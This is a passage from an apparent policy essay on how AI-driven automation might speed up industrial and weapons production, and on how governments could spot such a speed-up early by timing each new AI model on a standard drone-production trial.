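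Weak links could also make a large acceleration hard to foresee. Jones argues that growth accelerates only once AI has automated the vast majority of them. If a production process has ten steps of one month each, and AI makes them instantaneous one at a time, the process is only twice as fast after five steps but ten times as fast after nine. Modest gains in the early years are therefore consistent both with a large acceleration later and with AI never speeding up the last few steps.

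If superintelligence arrived suddenly, it could improve schedules, reduce rejects and run more shifts in existing plants within weeks, and outsiders might notice only when the weapons appeared. Existing tooling and the supply of parts would limit these gains. Much larger increases in output would require new buildings, machines and power connections, which are hard to hide and would usually give rivals months of warning. Cheap drones are the main exception, because small workshops can assemble them.

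A government could get earlier evidence by repeating the same small production trial with every new AI model. *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026) describes a contract that could serve as a template, which gives the American company Machina $9 million to show that its robots can build LUCAS attack drones at remote sites. If each new model had to set up the same production line with the same machines and budget, officials could measure the days until the first ten drones passed inspection. They could then see a sharp drop from one model to the next before anyone had built a large factory. Only the government that ran the trial would get this warning, and only if the developer let officials test the model before putting it to work.
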